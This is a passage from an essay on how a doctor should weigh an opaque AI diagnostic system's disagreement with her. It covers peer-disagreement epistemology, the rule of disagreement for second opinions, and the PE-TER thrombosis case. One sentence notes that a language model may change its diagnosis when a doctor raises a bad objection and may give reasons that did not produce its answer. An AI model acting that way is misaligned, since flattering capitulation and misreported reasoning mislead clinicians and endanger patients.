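Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, starts from what each party knows about herself. The dermatologist can be fairly sure that she is attentive, rested and sincere, but less sure about a colleague, who might be distracted or joking. In 2010, Lackey argued that this personal information can justify keeping a belief after a peer disagrees, if the person was already highly confident of it and had good reason to be. If her confidence was low or poorly supported, she should revise the belief substantially.

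Christensen's restaurant example shows where this works best. The five diners owe $43 or $45 each, so the whole bill is about $220 with the tip. If his friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole table owes, Christensen agrees that he needn't move towards her answer, however good her record.

Lackey would say that the diner is extremely confident that a share can't exceed the total, and that he can rule out joking or confusion in himself more firmly than in his friend. Christensen reaches a similar conclusion without breaking the independence principle, under which the diner can't use his disputed calculation against her. Before doing any arithmetic, the diner knows that people who sincerely and soberly work out a share almost never get an answer larger than the bill. He may therefore trust her answer less because it is absurd, but not merely because it differs from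 his $43, as an answer of $45 would.

A medical counterpart would be a program that dates pregnancies from ultrasound scans and reports 70 weeks. The doctor can dismiss that figure without finding out what went wrong. But a report of melanoma in an ordinary-looking mole is closer to the $45 case, because melanomas sometimes do look ordinary. The dermatologist is also only 80 per cent confident, which is less than the very high confidence Lackey requires, so on Lackey's view the dermatologist should probably revise her confidence.

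The system's opacity seems at first to help the doctor's case. She can't question the classifier as she could a colleague, and she can't tell whether a pen mark on the skin raised its score. In the interviews reported in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) point out in *Percentages and reasons* that AI systems occasionally make strange errors, which set their output apart from human reasoning. So on any given occasion, a doctor may know less about the system's state than about almost any colleague's.

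But Lackey's argument applies only if there is a likely fault that the doctor can rule out in herself and not in the other party. Knowing little about the other party isn't enough. Software doesn't joke, drink or lose sleep. It can receive the wrong image, or one from an unfamiliar camera, but if researchers tested it under ordinary clinical conditions, its measured error rate already includes some faults of this kind. A doctor who lowers her trust again because such a fault might have occurred is counting it twice. She has better grounds for lowering her trust if her clinic has just bought a camera that nobody used in the tests.

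Her knowledge of herself is also less useful than it seems. The oxygen-starved pilot feels clear-headed, and a tired doctor may misjudge how tired she is. The doubt is about whether the dermatologist misread the mole, not whether she was sincere, and she can't resolve it by examining her own mind.

The AI's opacity most strengthens the doctor's case for keeping her own diagnosis when she already has grounds to suspect the AI's answer. The friend who said $450 might explain that she had misheard and was giving the total for two tables, and so regain her credibility. An image classifier can't explain an absurd output in this way. But doctors have to distinguish impossible outputs, such as a pregnancy of 70 weeks, from surprising ones. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists can't do. An ophthalmologist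 who had dismissed its answers as nonsense would have been wrong.

### Whether an opaque output can give the doctor knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who adopts an AI system's output may not know it is true, even when it is. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer, and he has evidence that the system is reliable. They think he is still lucky if his belief is true, and therefore doesn't have knowledge.

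A stopped clock illustrates the second point. Someone who glances at it just when it shows the right time forms a true belief, but she doesn't know what time it is. Many philosophers explain this with a safety condition, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. A belief meets this condition if a belief formed in the same way would still be true in slightly different situations. Hers fails because she would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later.

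This condition alone might not trouble the doctor. If the system is working and was never close to failing, his belief seems safe. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use their own version, Safety*, which takes the doctor's perspective into account. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor knows something only if, relative to his own perspective, his belief could not easily be false.
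2. AI systems can malfunction, and a doctor who can neither follow the system's steps nor check its output can't tell whether this has happened.
3. So, relative to his perspective, a belief that rests on the output could easily be false, even if he has evidence that the system is reliable.
4. So he doesn't know what the system has told him.

The conclusion applies only to high-stakes cases. A natural reason is that a small chance of error matters more when an error could kill the patient.

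The argument gives the right result about the mole, but ADAE's error rate is enough to establish that result. Suppose the dermatologist adopts ADAE's report of melanoma and the mole really is a melanoma. She fails Safety* because she doesn't know whether the network responded to the lesion or to a pen mark. But in the German study, only 602 of the 902 lesions that ADAE reported as melanomas were melanomas. If a third of such reports are false, a report alone can't give her knowledge on any ordinary account, whether or not the system is opaque.

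Her own diagnosis has the same problem. Of the 934 lesions that the dermatologists in that study labelled as something other than melanoma, 174 were melanomas, or nearly one in five. Of the 669 that ADAE labelled this way, 51 were melanomas, or about one in thirteen. Both rates would probably be lower for less suspicious moles, but as far as she can tell, "benign" could still easily be false. If that is a reason not to adopt the classifier's diagnosis, it is equally a reason not to keep her own.

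Schmidt and colleagues could reply that she can check her own reasoning but not the classifier's. She can look at the border again, or notice that she forgot to ask about sunburn. How much this helps depends on how often a second look catches her mistakes. She can also check the classifier's output, though not its steps, by taking a biopsy. In the breast cancer case, however, no test done today can show whether the cancer will return, and even a recurrence wouldn't show that the predicted risk was correct. The argument therefore seems stronger against such predictions than against diagnoses that a pathologist can confirm within days.

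Safety* may also demand too much. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a discussion of AI in science, Peters (2024) notes that the conclusions of entirely human research are uncertain too, because reasoning from observed cases to new ones can always go wrong. He suggests that insisting on full transparency before trusting an AI system may be unusually demanding. One could make the same point about blood tests. A doctor can't see whether the laboratory's analyser malfunctioned this morning, yet most people would say she knows her patient's potassium level once she has read the result. A defender of Safety* can answer that laboratory staff regularly run control samples and would notice a fault. But a clinic could run a similar check on a classifier every morning, using images with known diagnoses. This would catch a general malfunction without making the system any less opaque, although it wouldn't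 catch an error about one particular mole.

According to *Beyond Automation*, what matters is whether a system's probability "can reasonably be treated as knowledge for this decision, in this patient". A probability of 0.43 is more than enough for the dermatologist to take a biopsy, even if she doesn't know what the mole is. She would need much more to tell the patient that he has melanoma. Schmidt and colleagues' argument gives her a good reason not to tell him so based on the output alone, but no reason to tell him that the mole is harmless.

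### What the doctor owes the patient

The requirement to understand an output might come from the doctor's duties to the patient instead. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views of when she may use an opaque output. The Explanation View requires that she be offered an explanation, produced after the output, that lets her understand why the system gave it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required of drugs and medical devices. The two views conflict when a system has passed the tests but comes without an explanation.

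*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts can't say how the training data produced a network's parameters, and inference opacity, where they can't say why the network gives a certain output for a certain input. The Explanation View is a response to inference opacity. Even if a company published all its training photographs, the dermatologist still wouldn't know why the network labeled this mole "melanoma".

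Holm defends the view against the charge that such explanations misrepresent the system. He replies that the ideal gas law also simplifies the behaviour it describes, yet helps people understand gases. The comparison shows that a simplified explanation can be genuine, but not that the existing ones help doctors in practice.

Holm's main argument for requiring explanations begins with evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to combine the best available evidence with their clinical expertise and the patient's values. The usual way to respect those values is shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together using shared information. Holm thinks this information should include the reasons for a recommendation, so validation alone isn't enough if the output comes without an explanation.

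Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, with removal of both breasts first, and lists the side effects. She will presumably want to know why this operation is more likely to have good results than a less drastic one. Her doctor can only say that the system has proved very accurate. Holm thinks this accuracy isn't enough to justify deferring to the system.

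"Good results" could mean several things. The system might have ranked the treatments by how long patients survived, or by how often the cancer came back, and this patient might care more about avoiding major surgery. If neither she nor her doctor knows what the ranking is based on, they can't tell whether it suits her. A report of melanoma raises a milder version of this problem. Whoever chose the threshold for reporting melanoma also decided how many unnecessary biopsies are worth accepting to catch one more case. But the dermatologist can find out the threshold without any explanation of the individual score.

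Holm says that a clinician may in some cases be justified in deferring to a system simply because of its validated accuracy, and that more seems to be required only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. The patient's values don't affect whether the mole is a melanoma, so nothing in Holm's argument stops the dermatologist from adopting the classifier's diagnosis. The decision to cut the mole out is partly the patient's, but to make it he mainly needs to know how likely the mole is to be dangerous, what scar to expect, and what could happen if he waits. He could choose sensibly without learning which features of the photograph mattered.

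The Explanation View, if taken as a strict condition, also conflicts with the ideals that Holm derives it from. It would make the dermatologist leave an unexplained report of melanoma out of her decision. But evidence-based medicine involves using the best available evidence, and shared decision-making involves sharing it with the patient. She could tell him that a well-tested program has flagged his mole, that about a third of such reports were false alarms in a large study, and that she disagrees with this one but can't say what prompted it. He would be better informed than if she kept quiet. Holm himself says, early in his article, that clinicians seem justified in using validated outputs as premises when they reason about what to do, and perhaps even obligated to do so. His argument is more plausible if it means that a doctor needs an explanation to base a recommendation on an output,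 but not to consider it. It would then support rejecting some outputs after considering them, but not ignoring them because they are unexplained.

The comparison with drugs hides a separate problem with validation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a rebuttal that people often take the results of drug trials to hold outside the trial, but a model's performance can fall severely even at another hospital in the same city. This is a good reason to distrust tests done elsewhere, but the hospital could address it by testing the system on its own patients, without needing an explanation of each output.

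### The standing of the system and of the doctor

Bjerring and Busch say that a doctor should treat a superior source as an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by a person's or system's intellectual abilities. On this approach, an expert needs more than a high proportion of right answers. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems don't have, and abilities that they don't display. A dermatologist who understands how melanomas develop can say what would change her mind about a mole, while the classifier only labels it. According to *New Publication*, a notice from Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), *Experts or Authorities?* allows AI systems only a weak kind of authority in certain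 contexts.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar argument by another philosopher, Boisseau. They say that people who compare AI with human experts needn't claim that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. They add that something might be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Even if that last claim is too strong, the case for deferring requires only that the source be more reliable than the doctor, as a thermometer can be without understanding fever.

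Ferrario and colleagues base their own proposal on the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can be spread over people and their tools. They argue that a person who successfully appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it. They hold that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and that any obligation to rely on superior knowledge is an obligation to rely on the hybrid. So the source to follow would be a dermatologist who uses the classifier well, not the classifier alone. That may be good advice for the patient, but it doesn't help the dermatologist when she and the classifier disagree, because the hybrid has no diagnosis until she has decided what to make of the output.

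Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, focuses more on what happens to the doctor, whose authority he thinks depends on being able to give reasons. Statistics describe groups of patients and leave what he calls an "epistemic gap" between the group and the individual. The doctor narrows this gap by combining the statistics with her other knowledge and judging what applies to her patient. Patients can question her about this, even if they can't always assess the answers. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes a similar expectation, that a doctor who gives a diagnosis should be able to trace the steps that led to it, at least afterwards.

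Like Grote and Berens, Funer sees a stalemate when an opaque system contradicts the doctor and she can't verify or refute its output. If she adopts the output, she loses her authority on that question, because her knowledge and experience don't help her interpret it. He also doesn't think she can pass the choice to the patient, who is vulnerable and even less able to settle it.

Even if Funer is right that the doctor loses this authority, it doesn't follow that she should keep her own diagnosis. A patient with a melanoma is better off with a correct diagnosis that the doctor can't explain than with a mistaken one that she can. Funer seems to accept much of this. He says that the change in the doctor's role isn't a sufficient reason to keep opaque systems out of healthcare, and he grants that a contrary output may improve treatment by making her re-examine her plan. He would also let opaque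 systems support decisions that are medical in a narrow sense, much as guidelines do, but he asks for more insight into a recommendation as the decision becomes more far-reaching. Labelling a mole fits the narrow category fairly well, but deciding whether to continue life support doesn't.

### Tacit knowledge and missing facts

Many doctors would defend their judgement by saying they can see things they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples was a medical student learning to read chest X-rays, a skill no list of rules would teach. At first the student can't see what the radiologist points out, but after some weeks the student begins to see it.

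Tacit knowledge is real, but it fits badly with Funer's argument. He thinks the doctor deserves trust because she can give her reasons, and someone who appeals to tacit knowledge is admitting that she can't give all of them. If her diagnosis comes from trained perception that she can't put into words, she is in much the same position as the classifier, and the natural way to assess either of them is by their record. London similarly says that clinicians' judgements are often opaque to others. Funer replies that one can at least question a clinician, but that helps only if her answers describe how she actually reached the diagnosis.

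The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed in 2009 that a person's intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had good feedback. Dermatologists get good feedback on the moles they remove, because a pathologist examines them. They get much less on the moles they leave alone. If one of those is a melanoma, months may pass before anyone finds out, and the patient may have gone to another doctor by then. A dermatologist has therefore had better training in judging that a mole is dangerous than in judging that it is harmless, and she relies on the second judgment when she rejects an AI diagnosis of melanoma.

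Facts that the system never received, such as that the mole has looked the same for ten years, are a better basis for keeping her diagnosis. *Why care resists coding* argues generally that healthcare datasets leave out part of the context in which people recorded the data, and *Lost in digitalization* criticizes data for disregarding the individual's lived experience. These omissions matter for diagnosis only when the missing facts bear on which disease the patient has. How long he has had the mole and whether he says it bleeds bear on whether it is malignant, while his feelings about scars do not, though they may decide whether he has a biopsy.

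A single fact that a formula leaves out can justify rejecting its prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we have just learned that he has broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Meehl and his colleagues later warned, however, that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. An exception is justified only when the fact is as relevant as the broken leg, which is rare.

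Having extra evidence is different from feeling confident, though a doctor may find it hard to tell them apart. The dermatologist in the earlier example gave melanoma a probability of 0.2 and raised it to 0.43 after the system's report. She now finds an old photograph in the patient's file that shows the mole unchanged over five years. If this kind of stability is five times as common among benign moles as among melanomas, her probability should fall to about 0.13, lower than before the report. If instead she looks at the same border again and feels sure that it is regular, her probability should stay at 0.43, because the border already helped to produce the original 0.2.

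A doctor can distinguish evidence about a mole from her own confidence by imagining that she is describing the case to a colleague who has seen the photograph and the classifier's report. If she told him the mole hasn't changed in five years, he would have a new reason to think it benign. If she said only that she felt sure, he would learn something about her, and how much that should change his view depends on how often she has been right when she felt this sure and the classifier disagreed.

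## The case for asking another doctor, and the case against any single rule

The dermatologist could also ask a real colleague about the case. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" that would require her to get another doctor's opinion if the system contradicts her diagnosis. If the system agrees with her, her diagnosis stands.

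The rule extends something hospitals already do. In German breast cancer screening, a second expert checks the first one's diagnosis by default, because readers differ considerably and false positives and false negatives can both do serious harm. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI system do the second reading and bring in another doctor only when its diagnosis conflicts with the first doctor's.

Kempt and Nagel start from disagreements between doctors. If a colleague has studied the same evidence with the same care and reaches a different diagnosis, they treat the two doctors as peers and apply the equal weight view. The doctor in charge should become less confident, and she can't set the other diagnosis aside without justifying herself. She can do this by talking to her colleague. He might point to an irregular patch on a mole's border, she might reply that the patient scratched it last week,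 and one of them may then change their mind.

An opaque classifier can't take part in such a conversation. Telling it her reasons won't change its score. If the dermatologist could adjust its settings, she might keep adjusting them until its output matched her diagnosis, and then it would no longer be a check on her. Kempt and Nagel accept that a good record is a practical reason to expect an accurate diagnosis. But they think that if she follows the system because of its record, she has only picked a side in the disagreement, not resolved it. To resolve it, she needs someone who can give reasons and respond to them.

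A language model does respond when a doctor objects, and it may change its diagnosis. But it may do so even when the objection is bad, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the diagnosis. So talking to it is at best a partial substitute for talking to a colleague.

Kempt and Nagel add an analogy in which a doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who disagrees with her and then dies before they can discuss it. They say we wouldn't allow her to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. This is hard to accept. If a pathologist reported melanoma and died that evening, no surgeon would disregard the report. Kempt and Nagel themselves say that legal responsibility usually stays with the doctor in charge, whatever the second opinion. The doctor loses the chance to question her colleague, which is a real loss, but his diagnosis is still as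 good evidence as it was before he died.

### Whether agreement needs justifying too

According to Kempt and Nagel, a doctor whose second opinion agrees with her "has no reason to assume" that she could be mistaken. Jongsma and Sand (2022) reject this in *Agree to disagree*, a commentary on their article. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, some of them bad, or by coincidence. They can find out why they agree by asking each other, but the dermatologist can't ask the classifier. If it labels the mole benign, she doesn't know whether it relied on the same features she did or on something irrelevant in the photograph.

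Jongsma and Sand conclude that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. So if another doctor is needed when the system's diagnosis differs from the first doctor's, because the system doesn't give its reasons, one is also needed when the diagnoses match. Every patient would then need two doctors as well as the system, and diagnosis would take longer than it did without the system. Jongsma and Sand think this may be a considerable reason to reject the rule.

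In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (2024), the philosopher Rand Hirmiz defends treating the two cases differently. She imagines a couple tasting wedding cakes who both prefer the red velvet, one for its sweetness and the other for its texture. They should order it even though their reasons differ. The example doesn't transfer well to diagnosis, because the couple's liking a cake is much of what makes it the right choice, whereas agreement that a mole is benign doesn't make it benign. But Hirmiz also argues that people generally need more justification for a belief when someone contradicts it than when someone confirms it, and the arithmetic supports this claim.

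In the Bayes' rule example, a report of melanoma raised the dermatologist's probability of melanoma from 0.2 to 0.43. A report of "benign" from the same system would lower it to (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08. She can't reconstruct either report, but the melanoma report gives her much more reason to reconsider her diagnosis.

Even so, she has reason to think she could be mistaken. A probability of 0.08 is still about a one in thirteen chance of a cancer that can kill, and whether that is low enough to send the patient home depends on how bad a missed melanoma would be. If the doctor and the system tend to miss the same melanomas, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the worst case, the system supports a doctor's wrong diagnosis and makes her surer of it. Pozzi and colleagues mention a name for this, "false confirmation". ADAE missed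 51 of the 653 melanomas in the German study, and under the rule no second doctor would have seen any of those that the dermatologist missed too.

A clinic could deal with much of this by sending another doctor a random sample of the cases where the first doctor and the system agree. That would show how often both are wrong, with a fraction of the work of reviewing every case.

### What doctors do when they consult each other

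In 2022, the ethicist Benjamin Lang questioned a different premise of the rule, that doctors who request a second opinion exchange reasons. A dermatologist may show a colleague a photograph in the corridor and hear only that it looks fine to him. The Canadian Medical Protective Association advises treating doctors to consider a consultant's advice strongly and to incorporate it if they find it appropriate. If they don't, a follow-up discussion "may be warranted". Evidently, advice can count as a second opinion without such a discussion.

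If doctors often accept a colleague's verdict without hearing his reasons, because they trust his training and record, the opaque system is less unusual than Kempt and Nagel suggest. They could fairly reply that they are describing how second opinions ought to work, and that a doctor can at least ask a colleague to explain. But if the exchange of reasons justifies the rule, the rule should require the doctors to discuss their reasons. As written, it requires only a second opinion, so a hospital could comply by collecting one-word answers.

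Asking a colleague will not always settle the matter either. Cancerworld's *Second opinions offend oncologists in two ways* reports that second opinions differed from the first in 2 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the study. Near the upper end of that range, a doctor who consults a colleague about her conflict with the system is quite likely to find that the colleague disagrees with her too.

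### A second doctor with the same blind spot

In a blog post about their article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel describe the other doctor's opinion as a way to break the tie. Whether this improves the diagnosis depends on whether the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, System B and the first doctor disagreed about 30 of 100 moles, and System B was right about 20 of them. Suppose a second doctor, who like the first would be right about 80 of the 100, looks at those 30 and casts the deciding vote.

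| Who decides the 30 disagreements | Correct among the 20 the first doctor gets wrong | Correct among the 10 she gets right | Total correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor alone | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| System B | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Second doctor, errors unrelated to the first's | 16 | 8 | 94 |
| Second doctor, 12 of 20 errors shared | 8 | 9 | 87 |
| Second doctor, all errors shared | 0 | 10 | 80 |

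The rule does better than either the first doctor or the system when the doctors' errors are unrelated, but if they share every error, it does no better than the first doctor alone and takes up a colleague's time. The rule beats System B only if the second doctor recognises more than half of the first doctor's mistakes. Doctors who trained in the same department and learned from the same textbooks may well fall short of that. The patient is then worse off than if the first doctor had followed the system, and both doctors are probably more confident than before.

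Hirmiz raises the extreme version of this objection. A system may be right because it detects something that few if any doctors can, and the rule then makes its advice nearly useless. For example, the network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but a second eye specialist would have been no more able to see the difference than the first.

Kempt and Nagel could reply that the rule is there to protect responsibility as well as accuracy. If two doctors have confirmed a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, nobody has to hold a machine responsible. But a patient whose melanoma two doctors have missed gains little from being able to hold both of them responsible. The rule would serve him better if the clinic chose a second doctor whose training differed from the first's, and if she judged the mole before hearing the first doctor's opinion. For a suspicious mole, though,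 a biopsy is usually a better way to settle the disagreement than asking a colleague, because it lets a pathologist look at the tissue itself, which neither the doctors nor the classifier have seen.

The rule could also require considerable extra staff time. Judging by the totals from the German study, ADAE and the dermatologists labelled between 265 and 683 of the 1,571 lesions differently, so the rule would have called for another dermatologist for between 17 and 43 per cent of lesions. The share would presumably be lower among ordinary moles, since every lesion in the study had looked suspicious. Kempt and Nagel concede that the rule gives up some of the efficiency that makes AI attractive. They also exempt places without doctors, where they think the need for some diagnosis outweighs the worry about who is responsible for it.

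A less obvious problem is that the rule makes disagreeing with the classifier more trouble than agreeing with it. A busy dermatologist who wants to avoid calling a colleague can look at the classifier's report first and arrive at the same diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel foresee this in their blog post, and suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the doctor has given her own diagnosis. The software would help, but she could still change her mind after seeing the report, and the rule gives her a reason to do so that is unrelated to the mole.

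### Sorting conflicts by their cause

Before calling a colleague, the doctor might check for a simple human or technical error. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) call any mismatch between the doctor's diagnosis and the system's a conflict, and sort conflicts by cause. They imagine a doctor who uses a system to help detect breast cancer in three patients.

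Kempt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict between a doctor and a diagnostic system, and count only the third as a disagreement. In the first, the doctor copies the patient's history wrongly and plans a first course of treatment, while the system correctly refers to earlier treatment. They call this a mistake. In the second, which they call a malfunction, the system reports very late-stage cancer in a patient who has no complaints, and is soon found to have misread the images. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the system reports early-stage cancer. Neither has made an evident error, and the doctor can see how the system might have reached its result and isn't certain enough to reject it outright.

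In the first two cases they recommend siding with whichever party made no error. That is sensible once somebody has found the error, but the three conflicts can look alike when the two diagnoses first appear. The doctor noticed the malfunction only because late-stage cancer without symptoms was so implausible. If the system had misread the same images as early-stage cancer, which often causes no symptoms, the case would have looked just like the third. So she can't use the scheme to work out which kind of conflict she has. It does give her good reason to recheck her own notes and the images the system received before she treats the conflict as a real difference of opinion. Rechecking takes a few minutes and doesn't require a second doctor.

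Kempt and colleagues call a disagreement "meaningful" if both positions are reasonable and the doctor can understand how the system reached its diagnosis, at least well enough to interpret it as an assessment of the evidence. Without that understanding, they say, disagreeing with the system is like arguing with a person who insists on something and refuses to give any reason. They consider disagreements that fail this test only apparent and group them with mistakes and malfunctions.

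This seems wrong for an opaque classifier. Suppose it correctly reports melanoma without giving a reason, and the dermatologist thinks the mole is benign. She can't understand how it reached its diagnosis, so by this test the disagreement isn't meaningful. Yet nothing has malfunctioned, and she may have examined the mole carefully. The report should still make her less confident that the mole is benign. Whether a disagreement is meaningful in this sense affects how well she can debate it, but doesn't settle how much weight she should give the report.

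They relax the test for radiomics, in which software analyzes scans for numerical patterns that a doctor couldn't assess by eye. They argue that a doctor who chooses such an analysis should expect surprises, so even a surprising result can count as a meaningful disagreement. But the dermatologist also chose to run the classifier. If that choice is enough, the requirement that she understand the diagnosis has little effect.

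The requirements for a doctor in a meaningful disagreement are less strict than the rule of disagreement. She may decide between the two diagnoses herself, and Kempt and colleagues even speak of her "prerogative to be wrong". But she needs reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's, and being willing to take the blame is not enough. This approach is easier to apply than the rule, and it fits the distinction between rejecting and dismissing, since she has to consider the system's diagnosis before rejecting it.

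### Dr Parker and PE-TER

Kempt and colleagues see conflict as an opportunity as well as a problem, and quote the philosopher John Dewey, who called it "the gadfly of thought". Pozzi and colleagues base their whole proposal on a similar idea. They think that deferring, overruling and asking another doctor can each be right on occasion, but that none works as a general policy.

They use the case of Dr Parker and her 75-year-old patient with the blood clot and the history of bleeding. The patient, who also has chronic kidney disease, arrived in the emergency department short of breath, with mild chest pain and a racing heart. Dr Parker plans to monitor the patient without blood thinners, but a fictional program called PE-TER recommends a full dose. PE-TER performs about as well as doctors do, and the hospital has used it for more than five years.

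Either could be right. As many as 30 per cent of patients with an acute clot in the lung die without treatment. But this clot is in a small outer artery, and such clots may not need treatment when the patient is likely to bleed. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against deferring to the AI because researchers often overstate how accurate AI systems are, and because accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify deferring anyway. Accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatments than for diagnoses, because a good treatment depends partly on which risks the patient is willing to take. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners, but PE-TER has no data on either.

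The example may make it too easy to justify rejecting the recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues say that PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and healthy overall, for whom the full dose worked best. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding doesn't belong in that group. If the recommendation is based on that comparison, Dr Parker has an ordinary reason to discount it, and someone who generally favors deferring to PE-TER could agree.

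They also criticise official guidance, including the European Union's AI Act and the World Health Organization's advice, which calls for people to be able to override AI systems. They object that it leaves doctors to work out when to do so, and a doctor who merely dislikes algorithms might override a reliable one. As a warning, they cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They admit that medicine lacks documented cases like this. They also partly acknowledge that having the power to override a system is different from having a policy of using it. So they have identified a gap in the guidance more than they have offered a rival answer to Dr Parker's question.

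They reject the rule of disagreement for this case because a clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, and because a second doctor might recommend yet another option, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. They add that the two doctors can exchange reasons only with each other, which doesn't resolve the disagreement with PE-TER. This last point is a strong objection, because the rule was meant to supply the reasoned exchange that the system can't provide, and neither doctor knows PE-TER's reasons.

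Pozzi and colleagues propose first asking what a disagreement is about. Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence, if the program relies mainly on the CT scan and she has also examined the patient. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for example if one treats the earlier bleeding as more serious than the other does. Or both recommendations may be cautious but guard against different harms, since the full dose protects against another clot and monitoring avoids a dangerous bleed.

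Each kind of disagreement suggests a different next step. If the program lacks a fact, Dr Parker can ask whether that fact would change the recommendation. If the conflict is about which harm matters more, she should ask the patient. If it is about how to weigh the earlier bleeding, she needs data on patients who took the drug after an earlier bleed. Pozzi and colleagues don't match steps to kinds of disagreement, but they list things a doctor could do, such as repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to a specialist.

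Opacity is a problem here too, because Dr Parker can usually find out what data PE-TER received but not how much weight it gave each item. Pozzi and colleagues note that working out the weights gets harder as a system takes in more kinds of evidence. She may be unable to tell whether PE-TER gave the earlier bleeding little weight or rated another clot as much worse than a bleed. She could run the program again without the bleeding history and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the history probably had little effect.

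### Whether disagreement is valuable

Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreement needn't always be resolved and can improve a decision by making the doctor more cautious and more critical of her own reasoning. On their account, if Dr Parker settles on a short course of blood thinners, she has made a better-informed decision without deferring to the program or overruling it.

It is better informed, but a compromise isn't better just because it lies between two proposals. A short course may protect the patient too little if the clot needs the full dose, and it risks bleeding without any benefit if the clot needs no treatment. The short course is right only if it offers the best balance of risks for this patient, and Dr Parker has to judge that on the medical evidence.

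The value of the disagreement also depends on its source. A coin toss that contradicted Dr Parker might make her think again too, but that wouldn't be a good reason to use one. PE-TER's disagreement is worth her attention because the program tends to be right and may detect patterns that she misses. Pozzi and colleagues partly rely on this when they say that a doctor and a system that track different indicators should count as independent sources. So although they want to move beyond asking who has authority, they still need to know how reliable each source is. Otherwise Dr Parker can't tell whether a disagreement should change her plan or only make her briefly reconsider it.

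### When time is short

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the urgency of the case counts against asking another doctor, but several of their own suggestions also take time. Phoning a colleague may be quicker than repeating a scan or gathering more evidence. Dr Parker also cannot suspend judgement about treatment until things become clearer. Her original plan was to give no drugs and watch the patient, so by waiting she would in effect reject PE-TER's recommendation.

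So the proposal gives her good questions but no way to decide if she can't answer them in time. Pozzi and colleagues accept something like this, since they conclude that a standard protocol for every type of disagreement on every occasion would be undesirable. They are probably right, but their conclusion doesn't rule out narrower protocols, and a hurried doctor needs one more than anybody. A hospital could agree in advance what to do when PE-TER recommends blood thinners and the doctor doesn't. She might have to check that the program received the bleeding history, ask the patient which risk worries them more, and then decide and record her reason. This could all be done at the bedside in a few minutes. Without an agreed procedure, she is likely to default to her original plan or to the program's recommendation.

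The rule of disagreement could serve as one such local protocol. It suits Dr Parker's patient badly but works for a disagreement about a breast scan, where a colleague can look at the images the same day and a few hours' delay does no harm.

### From treatment to diagnosis

Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that the patient has a small clot in the lung and differ only about what to do. Pozzi and colleagues chose a treatment decision because they think the debate's focus on diagnosis has made disagreements look simpler than they are. But this leaves open how much of their account applies to the dermatologist, who disagrees with the classifier about what the mole is.

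The doctor and the classifier can disagree because they have different evidence, since she usually knows things about the mole that the classifier doesn't. They can also weigh the same evidence differently, but in this case one side can be mistaken. How much an irregular border should raise the probability of melanoma depends on how often melanomas and harmless moles have one, which researchers can count. Differences in values mostly don't arise, except for those built into the classifier's threshold.

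Pozzi and colleagues also point out that illness often isn't a matter of yes or no. If a doctor and a system disagree about the stage of a cancer, for instance, the doctor can revise her estimate without giving up her diagnosis. The dermatologist has no middle position between "benign" and "melanoma". She and the classifier may both be wrong, if the mole is some other skin cancer, but they can't both be partly right. She can compromise only in how confident she is and in what she does next.

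Their claim that disagreements needn't be resolved is also less convincing here. Dr Parker may never learn whether the full dose would have been better, since nobody can treat the same patient both ways, but the dermatologist can find out within days whether the mole is a melanoma. If she leaves the disagreement open when a biopsy could settle it, the patient goes on living with a possible cancer. The clinic also loses a chance to learn which of the two tends to be right when they disagree.

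## Weighing doubt about the system's reasoning against the doctor's own doubt

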